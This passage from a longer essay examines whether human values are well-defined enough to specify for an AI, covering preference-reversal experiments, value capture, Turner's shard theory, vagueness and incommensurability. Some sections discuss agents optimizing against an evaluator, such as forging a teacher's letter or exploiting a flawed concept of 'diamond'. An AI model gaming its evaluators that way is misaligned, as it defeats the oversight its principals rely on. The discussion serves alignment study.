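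This defense works only where people's usage agrees. It settles that Ines wants to stay dry, and probably that the dolphin trainers wanted a clean pool, but not how many evenings of dancing are worth a lifetime of sweet tastes, or what someone wants in a world so strange that every model of them gives a different answer. There may be no fact about some of these cases, though neither the theorem nor Steiner's essays establish how many. An AI's designers could rely on common assumptions in the umbrella case, but for the rest they would have to choose some assumptions themselves or have the AI avoid the question.

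## The view that values are constructed and depend on context

People often give conflicting answers when they are asked the same thing in two different ways, even about something as simple as which of two bets is better. Many psychologists conclude that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one in order to answer. If they are right, a definition of someone's values would depend partly on how the question was asked. An AI that couldn't work out what Ines wants from her behavior could ask her, but its wording could affect her answer.

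### Conflicting answers about simple bets

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

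If both answers came from a single ranking of the bets, students would ask more for the bets they had picked. The table shows how often each combination occurred.

| | Higher price for safer bet | Higher price for riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safer of two bets, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time, and 127 of the students did so every time they chose the safer bet. Students rarely chose the riskier bet and put a higher price on the safer one.

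These students never played the bets, so they may not have thought very hard. In another of the experiments, 14 students played for real money with a roulette wheel. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. When they chose the safer bet, they still asked a higher price for the riskier one 56% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 88% of the gamblers asked a higher price for the riskier bet, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. A gambler's choice between the two bets was therefore almost no help in predicting which one they would price higher.

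Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the risk, but usually not by enough. A choice has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible winnings affected students' prices but not their choices, while the size of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. One student said that the two tasks had given him "two different perspectives on the problem".

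Random mistakes could explain some of this. According to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), the usual test for reversals compares how often people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher with how often they do the opposite. But random mistakes can make one pattern more common than the other even when no one's preferences reverse. Suppose 90 out of 100 people prefer the riskier bet, the other 10 prefer the safer one, and everyone prices the bet they prefer higher but chooses by flipping a coin. On average, 45 people will choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher, and only 5 will do the reverse.

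The students were not choosing at random, though. They rated most of their preferences as fairly strong, and the ratings were no weaker when their answers conflicted. In the experiment with 49 pairs, they chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the riskier bet had the smaller one. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he asked 500, 650 and then 550 points for the riskier bet.

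He could lose points because of these answers. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter could start again. Economists call this a money pump. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and urged them to remove their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

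Economists had reason to doubt these results, because their theories assume that people rank their options and choose the highest. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported a series of experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible faults in the earlier studies, including the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists. They paid participants according to their answers, allowed them to say they were indifferent, checked whether the order of the tasks mattered and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals persisted, as they did when other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on a desk in front of the participants.

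### Building a preference to answer a question

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews this research and concludes that people facing complex or unfamiliar decisions construct their preferences on the spot, using whatever methods the task suggests, rather than reading them off a "master list". He quotes a joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used to explain the idea, in which three baseball umpires describe how they call pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence best fitted the third umpire's view.

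One could reply that people have real preferences and are merely bad at naming prices. An experiment that Slovic ran with Tversky and Daniel Kahneman partly supports this. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $6. The experimenters would then have them choose between each bet and a sum in between, such as $4.50. Anyone who takes $4.50 over the riskier bet has overpriced it. Such overpricing explained nearly two-thirds of the reversals, and only 10% came from choices that were inconsistent with one another.

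But choices have their own distortions. In another study that Slovic describes, 67% of participants chose a highway safety program that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other participants saw the same two programs with one number missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues argue that people who have to choose look for a reason they can defend, so they favor the option that is better on the most important measure. An AI that learned from people's choices would therefore spend much more to save a life than one that learned from the numbers they filled in, and the experiment doesn't show which AI would have learned what people value.

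Reversals also occur without gambling. When participants considered receiving $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found a similar conflict in moral judgments. Across three studies, 500 participants compared a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. They gave effectiveness more weight when they filled in a value that made the treatments equal than when they chose between the treatments or rated them.

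*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment in which four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, answered questions about 28 pairs of gambles. Like people, the models frequently chose the safer gamble but valued the riskier one more highly, and their answers often conflicted even at the highest reasoning settings. Designers who hope to get a more consistent account of human values by having a model judge outcomes therefore can't assume that more reasoning will remove the inconsistencies.

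Slovic thinks that people who ask others about their values should help them construct those values rather than try to uncover ones that already exist. For example, economists ask people how much they would pay to protect a wetland. Most people have never considered this, so Slovic and two colleagues recommended helping them think through the different things at stake and build an answer they can defend. Slovic also quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suspects that "there exists nothing to be maximized", because people have many goals that they can't measure on one scale.

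This claim goes further than the experiments. They show that people have no fixed exchange rate between a chance of winning and an amount of money, but the participants presumably all preferred more money to less. Slovic limits his claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. However, a powerful optimizer would have to make many such decisions, and would also have to decide how to ask people about them.

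### The discovered preference hypothesis

Plott came to a different conclusion from the psychologists. *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) introduces the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent underlying preferences but make mistakes when a task is new to them, as the students did when they named odd prices for bets. As people practice and see the results, they discover what they prefer, and the inconsistencies disappear.

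If Plott is right, experience should remove reversals. The economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu tested this with real money pumps, which took money from participants whenever their answers conflicted. These participants quickly became consistent and remained so when they saw new bets. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that hardly anyone meets a money pump outside a confidence trick. People mostly protect themselves from confidence tricks with simple rules that don't require consistent preferences, such as ignoring offers from strangers at the door.

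Ordinary markets correct mistakes less reliably. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth $4 to someone who bids $6 for it. If the price is $5, they will overpay and have a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $7, they won't get the ticket and will have no reason to change their bid. So even if everyone has consistent underlying preferences, Loomes and colleagues would expect a market to correct only the mistakes that cost people something.

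Prices can also influence what people think a thing is worth. In one common type of auction, the person who asks the least sells at the second-lowest asking price, which is below what most participants asked. If participants treat that price as a hint, they will lower their own asking prices, especially for a risky bet, because they are less sure what it is worth. Reversals will become rarer even though nobody has discovered anything about their own preferences. Loomes and colleagues designed repeated markets to control for this effect. The gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up shrank with experience, as Plott would expect, but reversals did not become rarer.

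Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that a moderate amount of market experience removed the usual reversals, but more experience produced the opposite kind, in which people choose the riskier bet and put a higher price on the safer one. Participants tended to lower their bids after bad results. A researcher who stopped the experiment when the usual reversals had disappeared would have concluded that the market had revealed people's real preferences.

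Other evidence favors Plott. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people market experience in a field experiment, so that the results wouldn't simply reflect the kind of person who chooses to trade. He found that experience alone could remove the gap between buying and selling values. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment in which researchers assigned participants values for imaginary goods and had them learn these values by trying the goods. Participants learned most of the values and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds, but they became slower to try new goods and never learned some of the values. Participants in this experiment certainly had values to discover, because the researchers had assigned them.

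Even when people want to be consistent, it isn't clear how much this tells us. Earlier researchers asked people whether they accepted certain rules of consistent choice, then let those who broke a rule they had accepted revise their decisions. Critics objected that this method made the rules look too attractive and left out people who rejected them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) tested a modified version of the method and found that the worries about bias were justified.

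The discovered preference hypothesis is most plausible for things people buy repeatedly, such as coffee, because they can learn what they like from experience. People don't choose careers or decide whether to have children often enough to learn this way, and humanity can't practice choosing its long-term future. If people have hidden preferences about these things, they can't use a market to find them.

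### When a measure replaces a value

The experiments show that a question can influence an answer given a minute later, and a person's surroundings can influence their values for years. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that values emerge from what people do together, so an observer who records only behavior will often misunderstand those values. She cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where men would bet a large part of their yearly income at even odds on the clearly weaker bird. They did so to show loyalty and protect their reputations, but the bets look foolish to an observer who assumes they wanted money. She worries that an AI optimizing a simplified measure of such values could destroy the practices that gave them meaning.

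The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one way this could happen, which he calls value capture. A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a social setting that offers a simpler version of those values, usually a number, and the simple version takes over their reasoning. Nguyen's examples include step counts, grade point averages, citation rates and likes on Twitter. A person may join Twitter to understand others or to look for the truth with them, and end up wanting their posts to go viral.

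Suppose Marta walks in the woods because it clears her head, and swims on Thursdays because she enjoys her friend's company. Then she gets a watch that counts her steps. Swimming adds no steps, so she drops it, and she walks on a treadmill instead of in the woods because she can go faster. At first she would have admitted that steps were only a rough measure of what she wanted. A year later she really does want 12,000 steps a day and is proud when she gets them.

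This differs from an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. The planners at the Soviet nail factory still wanted useful nails, so they could see that something had gone wrong. Marta no longer wants what the number was supposed to measure, so she won't notice a difference between her step count and her goal. One might ask what is wrong with this, since she is getting what she now values.

Nguyen answers that people normally keep adjusting their values in light of experience. Before she bought the watch, Marta might have noticed that she came home happier from the pool than from the woods, and gone swimming more often. She has now handed that work to a company that knows nothing about her friend and chose the measure for its own reasons. Nguyen compares this to buying values "off the rack" when they should be tailored to a person's life. He thinks people are vulnerable to value capture because a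 clear number is easier to reason with and to justify to others than a subtle value.

This argument holds even if Marta's values were partly unformed before she bought the watch, because she would still have lost the ability to form them well. An adopted standard starts to do this kind of harm when she no longer asks what it is for. If a doctor told her to walk more after an operation, she could follow a step count for two months and then stop, without losing that ability.

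Value capture makes it harder to test a definition of human values by asking people whether they agree with it. Suppose a government published an official formula for well-being and had a powerful AI maximize it. After schools, employers and newspapers had used the formula for a generation, most people might sincerely say it described what they wanted. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the formula had been right to begin with.

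### Turner's account of values

The alignment researcher Alex Turner also thinks that values depend on context, but he regards this as good news. He defines values as influences on decisions, which he also calls shards. He takes "I value doing well at school" to mean that, in a range of situations, something in the speaker's mind favors plans that lead to things like learning, good grades and the respect of classmates.

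Turner's main example is a person who values candy. This person might have thousands of small influences on their behavior, built up over tens of thousands of rewarding experiences. One makes them reach for candy when they see it. Another makes them start planning how to get candy when they are hungry, their blood sugar is low, and candy seems available. A third makes their mouth water when they are fairly hungry and hear the word "candy". If the third disappeared, the person would still value candy in the ordinary sense. Many other changes would also make little difference, but if their brain replaced the concept of candy with the concept of a flower, they might start eating flowers.

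Turner concludes that to speak literally of maximizing such a value is a "type error". Programmers use this term for an attempt to do something to the wrong kind of object, such as taking the square root of a word. The difference is easy to see when we write down what each thing does:

utility function: outcome → number
candy influence: situation → push toward some actions

It makes sense to ask which outcome gets the highest number only when something assigns the numbers. The influence that leads a person to seek candy may not assign numbers to outcomes or even rank them. A search for whatever would make the relevant neurons fire as fast as possible would probably turn up a bizarre stimulus rather than a future with a lot of candy. Turner is confident that nothing in his brain computes a "true name" for his values, which is Wentworth's term for a formulation that withstands strong optimization.

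This is a good reason not to expect a brain scan to find a utility function. It doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell, who are looking for the shortest description of a person's rewards, because such a description could exist even if no single part of the brain corresponded to it.

Turner's more important claim is that values don't need a true name to work well. He imagines a mother whose child is misbehaving at school, and who could make the child care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. A child who cares about his mother's evaluation has a reason to look for any plan she would rate highly, including forging a letter from the teacher. To keep this child working, she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. A child who cares about working hard has no use for the letter, because forging it doesn't get any work done.

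In the first case, the child uses their intelligence against the mother's judgment, while in the second they use it to pursue something they value. Turner means this when he says that values steer optimization and are not optimized against. He thinks many alignment researchers have made their task harder than necessary by imagining an AI that searches all possible plans for the one that some evaluator scores highest. Hardly any evaluator would stay reliable under such a search, but a person who values candy doesn't search that way.

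The number of plans matters because of the optimizer's curse: the best-looking option tends to be one the planner has overrated. If the plans are equally good and the errors in judging them follow a bell curve, the best-looking of three will be overrated by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a billion by about six. Turner might pass over the best of three research projects because he was in a bad mood when he considered it, but he doesn't expect that mistake to be fatal.

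Turner also expects agents that can think about their own thinking to avoid the worst errors. An AI that wants to make diamonds could simulate hostile superintelligences, which would persuade it that running the simulation was a wonderful way to make diamonds. But it can predict that this would produce very few diamonds, so it has a reason not to start. He compares this to a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays at a certain vacation home. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away because of his better values.

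### Whether contextual values would merge into one ranking

An agent whose values depend on context can waste a lot of effort. Suppose that every Sunday, Leo pays a friend a dollar to lock up his candy, and every Wednesday he pays another dollar to get it back. Once he notices that he spends two dollars a week to end up where he started, he has a reason to settle how much he wants the candy. If he settled every such conflict, he might end up with one consistent ranking of outcomes. Maximizing his values would then no longer be a type error, and any flaw in the ranking could matter a great deal.

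The interviews with Lichtenstein and Slovic's students give this argument some support, since nine of the eleven eventually changed an answer. But Leo could also stop paying his friend, which would save him two dollars a week without requiring him to decide how much candy is worth compared with his health or a trip to Portugal. An agent that fixes conflicts as it encounters them may never need a complete ranking and may be content to leave some options unranked. Turner himself considers the role of reflection in such values complicated and uncertain.

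Even if reflection did produce a single ranking, that ranking might not have existed beforehand. The student who preferred the safer bet but asked 150 points more for the riskier one could become equally consistent by lowering his price or by changing his choice. A different order of questions might lead him to a different ranking, much as the order of two arguments determined what Nora concluded about distant children.

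An agent with a consistent ranking could still consider only a few sensible plans at a time. The danger Turner describes comes from combining a flawed ranking with a very wide search. So the argument from wasted money weakens his claim that values have nothing to maximize, but not his advice about how an agent should look for plans.

### Whether a strong planner can avoid fooling itself

Turner sketches a planning program for the diamond-making AI. The program starts with the plan of doing nothing and generates five possible changes. It adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, then generates five more, and continues until it can't find an improvement. It never compares all possible plans, but after a million rounds it could have considered five million changes, and it will have kept the ones that looked better, including some that only looked better because of an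 error. With enough rounds, this process could become much like the search he wants to avoid.

Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out, and an agent that understood this risk could stop early or double-check its predictions. These precautions should work against tricks that the agent can recognize, but they won't help when its own concept is at fault. If the agent's concept of a diamond includes some cheap crystal that a jeweler would reject, it may fill warehouses with the crystal. It has no reason to avoid this plan, since by its own standards it has made diamonds, but the mistake would matter to whoever wanted diamonds from it.

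The same can happen with small differences between values. Turner compares two students, one who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning. Both will probably study hard and get good grades, and he is right that neither needs perfect values to do well at school. But if the first student could change the school's records without anyone finding out, the difference might matter. How well an imperfect value works can depend on how much power its owner has.

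Marta's case raises a further difficulty because she is reflective and never looked for a way to deceive herself. A company offered her the watch. Turner's argument explains why an agent wouldn't seek out situations that corrupt its own judgment, but other people and other AI systems may be seeking them out on its behalf. The man can avoid the vacation home because he knows what happens there, but people usually don't notice value capture when it happens to them.

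### What happens when the context changes

Contextual values work best in situations similar to the ones that formed them. Turner accepts this and argues that an agent's values don't have to be good in every situation, because the agent can avoid situations where they aren't. But Byrnes's objection to Steiner, that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, applies here too.

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to offer people a treatment that permanently removes hunger. Many of the reasons people value candy depend on being hungry, as do the pleasures of cooking for friends or breaking a fast. The AI could ask people now, but they formed their values in a world where everyone gets hungry, and they may have no settled view about life without it. It could predict what they would say after the treatment, but the treatment would have changed the values they used to judge it. Their answer may also depend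 on whether the AI asks them to choose or to say how much hunger is worth to them, as the highway study shows.

Doctors face a smaller version of this problem. Slovic discusses the philosopher MacLean's view that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor can't simply provide information and leave the decision to them. In MacLean's view, the doctor is helping to create the preference, and should do so knowingly and without dominating the patient. MacLean gives no simple rules for how to do this, except that the conversation has to be longer and more of an exchange than usual. An AI explaining a life without hunger to billions of people would be in the doctor's position, and most of those people would have nobody else to ask who understood the option as well.

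## The view that values are vague or plural

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that there is no complete ranking of outcomes for a definition of human values to capture. Someone who answered every question about a life without hunger calmly and consistently, however an AI phrased it, might still say that such a life would be neither better nor worse than their present one, nor exactly as good. These philosophers and researchers think that such answers are often correct. Some attribute this to vagueness in words such as "happy" and "good". Others think that people value several different things that no common scale can measure.

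### Concepts that split at the extremes

The blogger Scott Alexander made an influential case in 2018 that values are vague, using physical strength as an analogy. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip too, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. The word "strong" covers both, so it works well for comparing Mike Tyson with an 80-year-old woman, but not for comparing him with another champion who has weaker arms and a better grip.

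Alexander thinks the word "happy" is similar. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries come first. Latin American countries come first when the question is about positive emotions, and African countries when it is about whether life is meaningful. A child learns the word from clear examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, but these examples fit many rules. One child may learn a rule that depends mainly on how people rate their lives, and another a rule that depends mainly on their emotions. As adults, both will say that Costa Ricans are happier than North Koreans, but they will disagree about Costa Ricans and Finns. If such disagreements are rare enough, they may never notice that they mean different things by the word.

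Alexander argues that moral words have the same problem on a larger scale. Nearly every moral system condemns stealing from the poor. But someone who thought pleasure was the only good, and had unlimited power, might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer with the same power might make everyone sing hymns forever. Alexander compares this to the trains in the San Francisco Bay Area, where several lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then go to opposite ends of the map. Someone who has traveled only on the shared track can't tell which line they have been following. Alexander suspects that he has been trying to follow all of them at once, so every destination beyond West Oakland seems repugnant to him.

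This differs from the extremal kind of Goodhart's law because Alexander's two adults have no true goal for a proxy to diverge from. The examples from which they learned the word did not determine what it means for Finns.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that happiness is a misleading example, because positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated. The most meaningful lives involve constant struggle against adversity, which isn't very enjoyable. If this is right, the two parts of happiness conflict in ordinary life as well as at the extremes, which makes the concept harder to define.

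One of Alexander's readers suggested settling the matter statistically, by finding the single line through the data that captures most of the variation. Others replied that such a line shows how the measures vary together, not how much each one matters. Someone who thinks that only meaning counts would have no reason to adopt it. Another reader concluded that people should stay in the region where moral systems agree. That is sensible advice for anyone who can't remake the world, but a being designing an afterlife would have to choose between the hymns and something else, and a sufficiently powerful AI might face similar choices.

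### Moral indefinability

Richard Ngo, who doubts that anyone has a canonical idealized self, defends a broader claim he calls moral indefinability. He thinks that no ethical theory can give acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary rules as philosophers want. His main reason is that moral intuitions evolved to help small groups cooperate. Many pressures, some of them conflicting, shaped these intuitions, so there is no reason to expect the intuitions to be consistent when people apply them to the whole future.

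For example, most people think that killing a child is terrible but that not having one is fine. Many also think that human extinction would be terrible even if it happened only because people stopped having children. A theory that counts the lives of people who might have existed explains the judgment about extinction, but it seems to make every childless couple responsible for a serious loss. Ignoring those lives avoids this problem, but then extinction through childlessness seems harmless.

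Ngo expects people to find that they would rather relax their standards for theories than give up judgments like these. They might accept a theory that gives no answer to some important questions, or one that uses different principles above and below some arbitrary number of lives. He also thinks that giving a maximizer a precise goal is dangerous, because it would look for odd cases that satisfy any exact definition of welfare to an extreme degree. He prefers to aim for more good things in general without trying to get the most.

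One reader wondered how Ngo's view differs from saying that morality is hard to define. The difference is that Ngo thinks more work won't help unless people change what they expect from a theory. But he supports this mostly with a list of conflicts, which doesn't prove that nobody will resolve them. Another reader pointed out that people vary in which intuitions they would sacrifice. Some care so much about simplicity that they will accept a conclusion most people find repugnant. They may find a precise theory acceptable, so morality could be definable for one person and not for another.

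### Values without a common measure

The argument from plurality is that values may lack a common measure even if the words for them are precise. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the modern debate to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who suggested in a 1958 lecture that different types of liberty might clash as absolute and incommensurable values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Berlin's view to AI. A utility function has to rank every outcome. The paper argues that if liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Anyone who writes a utility function must then choose arbitrary weights, leave something out, or change the weights from case to case and end up with circular rankings.

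This argument is incomplete, because things without a common unit can still be ranked. Someone may be certain that saving a friend's life is better than seeing a beautiful sunset, even though no unit measures both. A utility function can record that ranking with numbers that show only order, like the numbers a librarian might give to books arranged alphabetically. To rule out a utility function, a pluralist must show that some pairs of outcomes have no ranking at all.

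The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test for finding such pairs in 1986. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses to explain the argument, is a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinetist. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, named this reasoning the small-improvement argument:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
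2. A slightly improved legal career, with the same work and a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were exactly equal, the improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equal.

The original legal career is therefore not better than the musical career, worse than it, or equally good. Suppose a utility function assigns 50 to the original legal career and 51 to the improved one. By step 1, the musical career must also score 50, because any other number would make either it or the original legal career better. But then the improved legal career scores higher than the musical career, which contradicts step 3, so no number for the musical career is consistent with both steps.

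The argument relies on the judgments in steps 1 and 3, and both could be mistaken. When a person can't tell which career is better, there may be an answer they don't know. Some philosophers argue that the logic of words like "better" requires one of any two things to be at least as good as the other. The most popular objection is that the person is right to hesitate but has misdescribed what makes the case hard.

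### Parity or vagueness

Raz concluded that the two careers can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that they may be related in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Two options are on a par if they are comparable and neither is better, but they are too different to be exactly equal. She argues for this by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step can't make two such different artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

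This argument is less persuasive than it looks, because a similar one would show that no one is bald. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing all of them does. A small step may seem to make no difference only because the boundary is unclear.

The philosopher John Broome thinks unclear boundaries explain all of these cases. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (2009), he asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, and believes the question has no determinate answer. Broome analyzes vagueness in terms of sharpenings, which are ways of making a vague word precise without changing its clear cases. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. On each sharpening of "better", the legal career is better than the musical one, worse, or equal to it, but different sharpenings give different results. So step 1 of the small-improvement argument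 is not definitely true. The person can say only that neither career is definitely better, which does not show whether they are equal.

Broome originally argued that vagueness leaves no room for anything like parity. He relied on the collapsing principle, which says that if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. The philosopher Luke Elson gave a counterexample based on his own holiday preferences. He prefers large countries to others and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France may be better than Ireland. By the principle, France is then definitely better, which is possible only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies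 that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson agrees with Broome that apparent cases of parity are vague, but argues for this without the principle.

In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome relies more on a puzzle about a student in occupied France, an example he takes from Jean-Paul Sartre. The student can stay with his mother, who needs him, or leave to join the Free French in Britain. On Monday he could leave by a fairly safe route, but he decides to stay. By Tuesday that route has closed, and he decides to leave by a dangerous one. Neither choice seems wrong by itself, but he has taken the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

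On Broome's account, he definitely made a mistake, though there may be no fact about whether he made it on Monday or Tuesday. Every sharpening ranks the safe route above the dangerous one. So on every sharpening, either the safe route is better than staying, and he was wrong on Monday, or staying is better than the dangerous route, and he was wrong on Tuesday.

Chang replies, in the same collection, that the student need not have made a mistake. She thinks hard choices are points where people can change the direction of their lives, even if they lose something by it, and that by committing to an option a person can create a new reason to choose it. She also argues that vagueness can't explain why the choices are hard. We can settle whether a borderline bald man is bald by deciding to call him bald, but if the student arbitrarily decided to call leaving "better", he would still wonder which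 option was better.

The disagreement matters when designers give an AI one precise ranking. If Broome is right, they have picked one acceptable way of making "better" precise, and nothing in the ranking is definitely false. If Chang is right, the ranking is false wherever it puts one option above another that is on a par with it. Neither philosopher thinks there is a single complete ranking for the designers to find.

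A series of offers could lead an AI without a complete ranking to the same bad result as the student. The AI could avoid this by following a rule that the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested and that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses: never accept an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. This rule would have kept the student from taking the dangerous route on Tuesday, but it would also have kept him from acting on a change of heart. Chang would consider that a loss for a person, though it might be acceptable in a machine.

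### A set of utility functions

There is a simple way to represent an incomplete ranking. Instead of one utility function, we use a set of them, 𝒰, containing every function that is an admissible account of someone's values. One option is definitely better than another only if all the functions agree:

X is definitely better than Y when u(X) > u(Y) for every u in 𝒰

For Broome, each function would correspond to a sharpening. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz instead counts one thing as better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and the two as on a par if reason permits either preference. Each function in 𝒰 would then represent one permissible set of preferences. His *Incommensurability and Vagueness* develops a model that allows for both vagueness and incommensurability, so we can use the mathematics without choosing between them.

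Suppose Hana is deciding where to live and cares about political freedom and material security. We can write each option as a pair of amounts, with freedom first. One admissible function gives freedom a weight of 0.6 and security a weight of 0.4, and the other reverses the weights.

| Option | Score with weights 0.6, 0.4 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |
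| (100, 0) | 60 | 40 |
| (0, 100) | 40 | 60 |
| (45, 45) | 45 | 45 |

Both functions rank (6, 6) above (5, 5), so if these are the only options, it doesn't matter which function an AI uses on Hana's behalf. It matters a great deal if the options are (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45). The AI would then send her to a country with complete freedom and no security if it used the first function, and to one with complete security and no freedom if it used the second. Each function ranks the other's top choice below (45, 45).

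The example also passes Raz's test. Improving (100, 0) to (101, 0) makes it definitely better than before, but not definitely better than (0, 100), which still scores higher on the second function, 60 to 40.4.

For an option with amounts a and b, the two scores differ by

(0.6a + 0.4b) − (0.4a + 0.6b) = 0.2(a − b)

As in Alexander's train map, the functions nearly agree about balanced options and disagree more about lopsided ones. When a country's amounts of freedom and security differ by 5, their scores differ by one point. For (100, 0) the gap is 20 points, and for (1,000,000, 0) it is 200,000. Most options in ordinary life are fairly balanced, so people rarely have to decide exactly how much weight each good deserves. A powerful optimizer can find or create much more lopsided options, and the choice of weights then determines which good Hana loses entirely.

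The set alone doesn't give the AI a reason to pick the balanced option, because none of the three is definitely better than another. The AI needs a further rule. If it picks the option with the highest minimum score, which is the kind of caution Steiner recommended for conflicting models of a person, it will choose (45, 45), because each extreme has a minimum of only 40. If the balanced option were (39, 39) instead, the AI would choose an extreme under the same rule.

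Gambles cause a stranger problem. A coin toss between the two extremes has an expected score of 50 on both functions, which makes it definitely better than (45, 45). Yet Hana could reasonably refuse the toss, because she would be certain to lose either all her freedom or all her security. The problem arises partly because both functions count the hundredth unit of freedom as much as the first. If we take the square root of each amount before applying the weights, the balanced option scores about 6.7 on both functions, and neither extreme scores more than 6 on either. Whoever specifies the set of functions therefore has to get their shape right as well as their weights.

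*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and recommends several ways of representing them in AI systems. One is to give each option an interval instead of a single number, so (100, 0) would get the range 40 to 60. Intervals are compact, but they lose information. The range for (99, 0) is 39.6 to 59.4, which overlaps almost completely with the range for (100, 0), even though every function prefers (100, 0). Another method avoids this problem by keeping a separate score for each good.

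### Sharp boundaries that nobody can know

The philosopher Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of epistemicism, the view that vague words have precise boundaries but we can't know where they are. On this view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. How people use the word "bald" determines this number, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere and nobody would have noticed, so even someone who guessed the number correctly would only have been lucky.

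If epistemicism is true of "better", Hana's values may have one correct weighting, such as 0.53 for freedom and 0.47 for security. "Human values" could then refer to something completely definite that nobody could ever write down. Epistemicism also explains why studying two careers for longer, or asking an expert, often doesn't help. Many philosophers find it incredible that the way people ordinarily use words could determine a weight to two decimal places. This seems even harder to believe about values than about baldness, because people disagree even about clear cases of goodness.

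An AI might treat Hana differently depending on which view its designers hold. If one weighting is correct and the AI doesn't know which, it makes sense to average each option's scores across the weightings, as with Steiner's ten models of what someone likes to eat. If her two weightings are equally likely, each extreme averages 50 and the balanced option averages 45, so the AI picks an extreme. If neither weighting is uniquely correct, the designers can have the AI compare each option's lowest score instead, and it picks the balanced option.

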